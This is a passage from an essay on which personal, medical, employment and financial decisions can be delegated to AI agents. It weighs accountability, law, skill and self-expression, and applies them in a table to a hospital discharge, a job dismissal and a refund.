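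Valente judges actions by whether anyone can undo them, how serious their consequences are, how far they express who the person is, and whether there is time for review. Actions that are fully irreversible and highly personal form a "non-delegable core", which no agent may carry out alone, even if it is capable and the user consents. The examples are:

- starting or ending important personal or professional relationships;
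- irrevocable financial commitments above a threshold the user sets;
- public statements in the user's name when the stakes are high;
- medical decisions with irreversible physical effects;
- legal filings and binding contracts.

The first and third fit Scanlon's argument well. The others seem to be on the list mainly because mistakes would be serious, and a more reliable agent would weaken that reason. Buying a train ticket makes a binding contract, but hardly anyone needs to do it personally. In the discussion below the proposal, Valente adds an agent's creation of another agent to the core, arguing that it scores near the maximum on all four properties, including the personal one. But a coding agent that starts a second agent to search some files does nothing its user would recognise as self-expression, so criteria that include this case could include almost any task.

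Banning delegation even when a person consents is also hard to defend for that person's own affairs. Someone with a severe illness might reasonably want an agent to file a benefits claim before a deadline. A legal ban makes more sense where delegation would harm others, as it might if millions of people handed their votes to a few companies' agents.

### Replies to these arguments

Refusing to use a better agent harms people too. Suppose doctors make a serious mistake in 3 of every 1,000 discharges, and an agent would make one in 1,000. In a hospital with 20,000 discharges a year, keeping the decision with doctors would lead to 40 more serious mistakes. A person's ability to explain what happened is unlikely to console an injured patient. This argument is strong when the goal is to get the right result, as in medicine, and weaker when it matters who decides. It also assumes that the agent's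 advantage has been measured on real patients.

Another answer is that an agent can draft while a person decides. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, shows how this might work in a billing department. At first, the agent looks up the account and drafts a reply, which an employee edits and sends. Later, the agent may send standard answers about invoices when the records match, but it can never waive a fee without an employee's approval. Each increase in its authority needs a new decision based on evidence from that task.

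The separation can disappear without anyone intending it. Holmström warns that a one-click "send" button can turn advice into action, and that people may become less engaged while remaining formally accountable. The coin-flip trial described earlier suggests that even experts tend to adopt the option an agent argues for. For a dismissal or a serious apology, the person should therefore decide what to do and why before the agent drafts anything. The agent can then help with the wording or check the facts.

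The last reply is that people already delegate such matters to other people. Lawyers file claims, assistants write letters that executives sign, and voters who can't reach a polling station appoint a proxy. So a person doesn't have to carry out every step. In most of these cases, though, the person still makes the choice. The voter, for example, tells the proxy how to vote. When people hand over the choice too, as with a trustee who manages money for a child, the law gives the trustee personal duties, and a court can remove a trustee. An agent has no such duties, so its supplier or user would have to take them on. For some tasks, such as ending a relationship, asking a friend to do it isn't much better than using software.

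### A discharge, a dismissal and a refund

The four reasons give different answers for different tasks. The table applies them to three decisions, using EU law.

| Reason | Medical discharge | Dismissal from a job | $2,000 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to answer for it | Strong: a clinician should be able to explain it to the patient | Strong: the employee is owed reasons about their own case | Moderate: the shop can explain its policy and pay for mistakes |
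| Law | Article 22 probably applies; Article 14 will from August 2028 if the system is a high-risk medical device | Article 22 applies; Article 14 will from December 2027 | Usually neither, unless the loss would seriously affect the customer |
| Skill | Strong: clinicians must recognise a patient who isn't ready to leave | Weak: few managers need regular practice | Moderate: employees need to recognise fraud |
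| A person's own decision | The patient's choice to accept treatment or go home is; the clinician's judgement isn't | Partly: the manager is ending a relationship | No: the money is worth the same whoever approves it |

In the hospital example, a clinician signs every discharge. That is right for now, mostly for reasons of safety, skill and accountability. If trials showed that an agent judged routine discharges much more safely than clinicians, the hospital could make a senior doctor accountable for the whole system, let clinicians practise on a share of the cases, and keep a clinician available to any patient who objects. Patients should still make their own choices, however good the agent became.

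Better performance matters much less for the dismissal. An agent might be fairer than a prejudiced manager, and the company should use that fairness, for instance to check whether the manager treated similar cases alike. But a manager should still hear the employee's side, make the decision and deliver it in person. Losing a job can upend someone's life, and the employee can reasonably expect somebody at the company to have thought about their case and be willing to defend the decision to them.

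The refund is the easiest to delegate. An employee approves it today because someone has to open the box, and because ten camera claims a month provide too little evidence about the agent. If a reliable inspection and a longer record solved both problems, none of the four reasons would require an employee to approve each payment. But if the agent refuses a refund for suspected fraud, the customer is accused of dishonesty and loses $2,000, so they should be able to appeal to a person who can reverse the decision.
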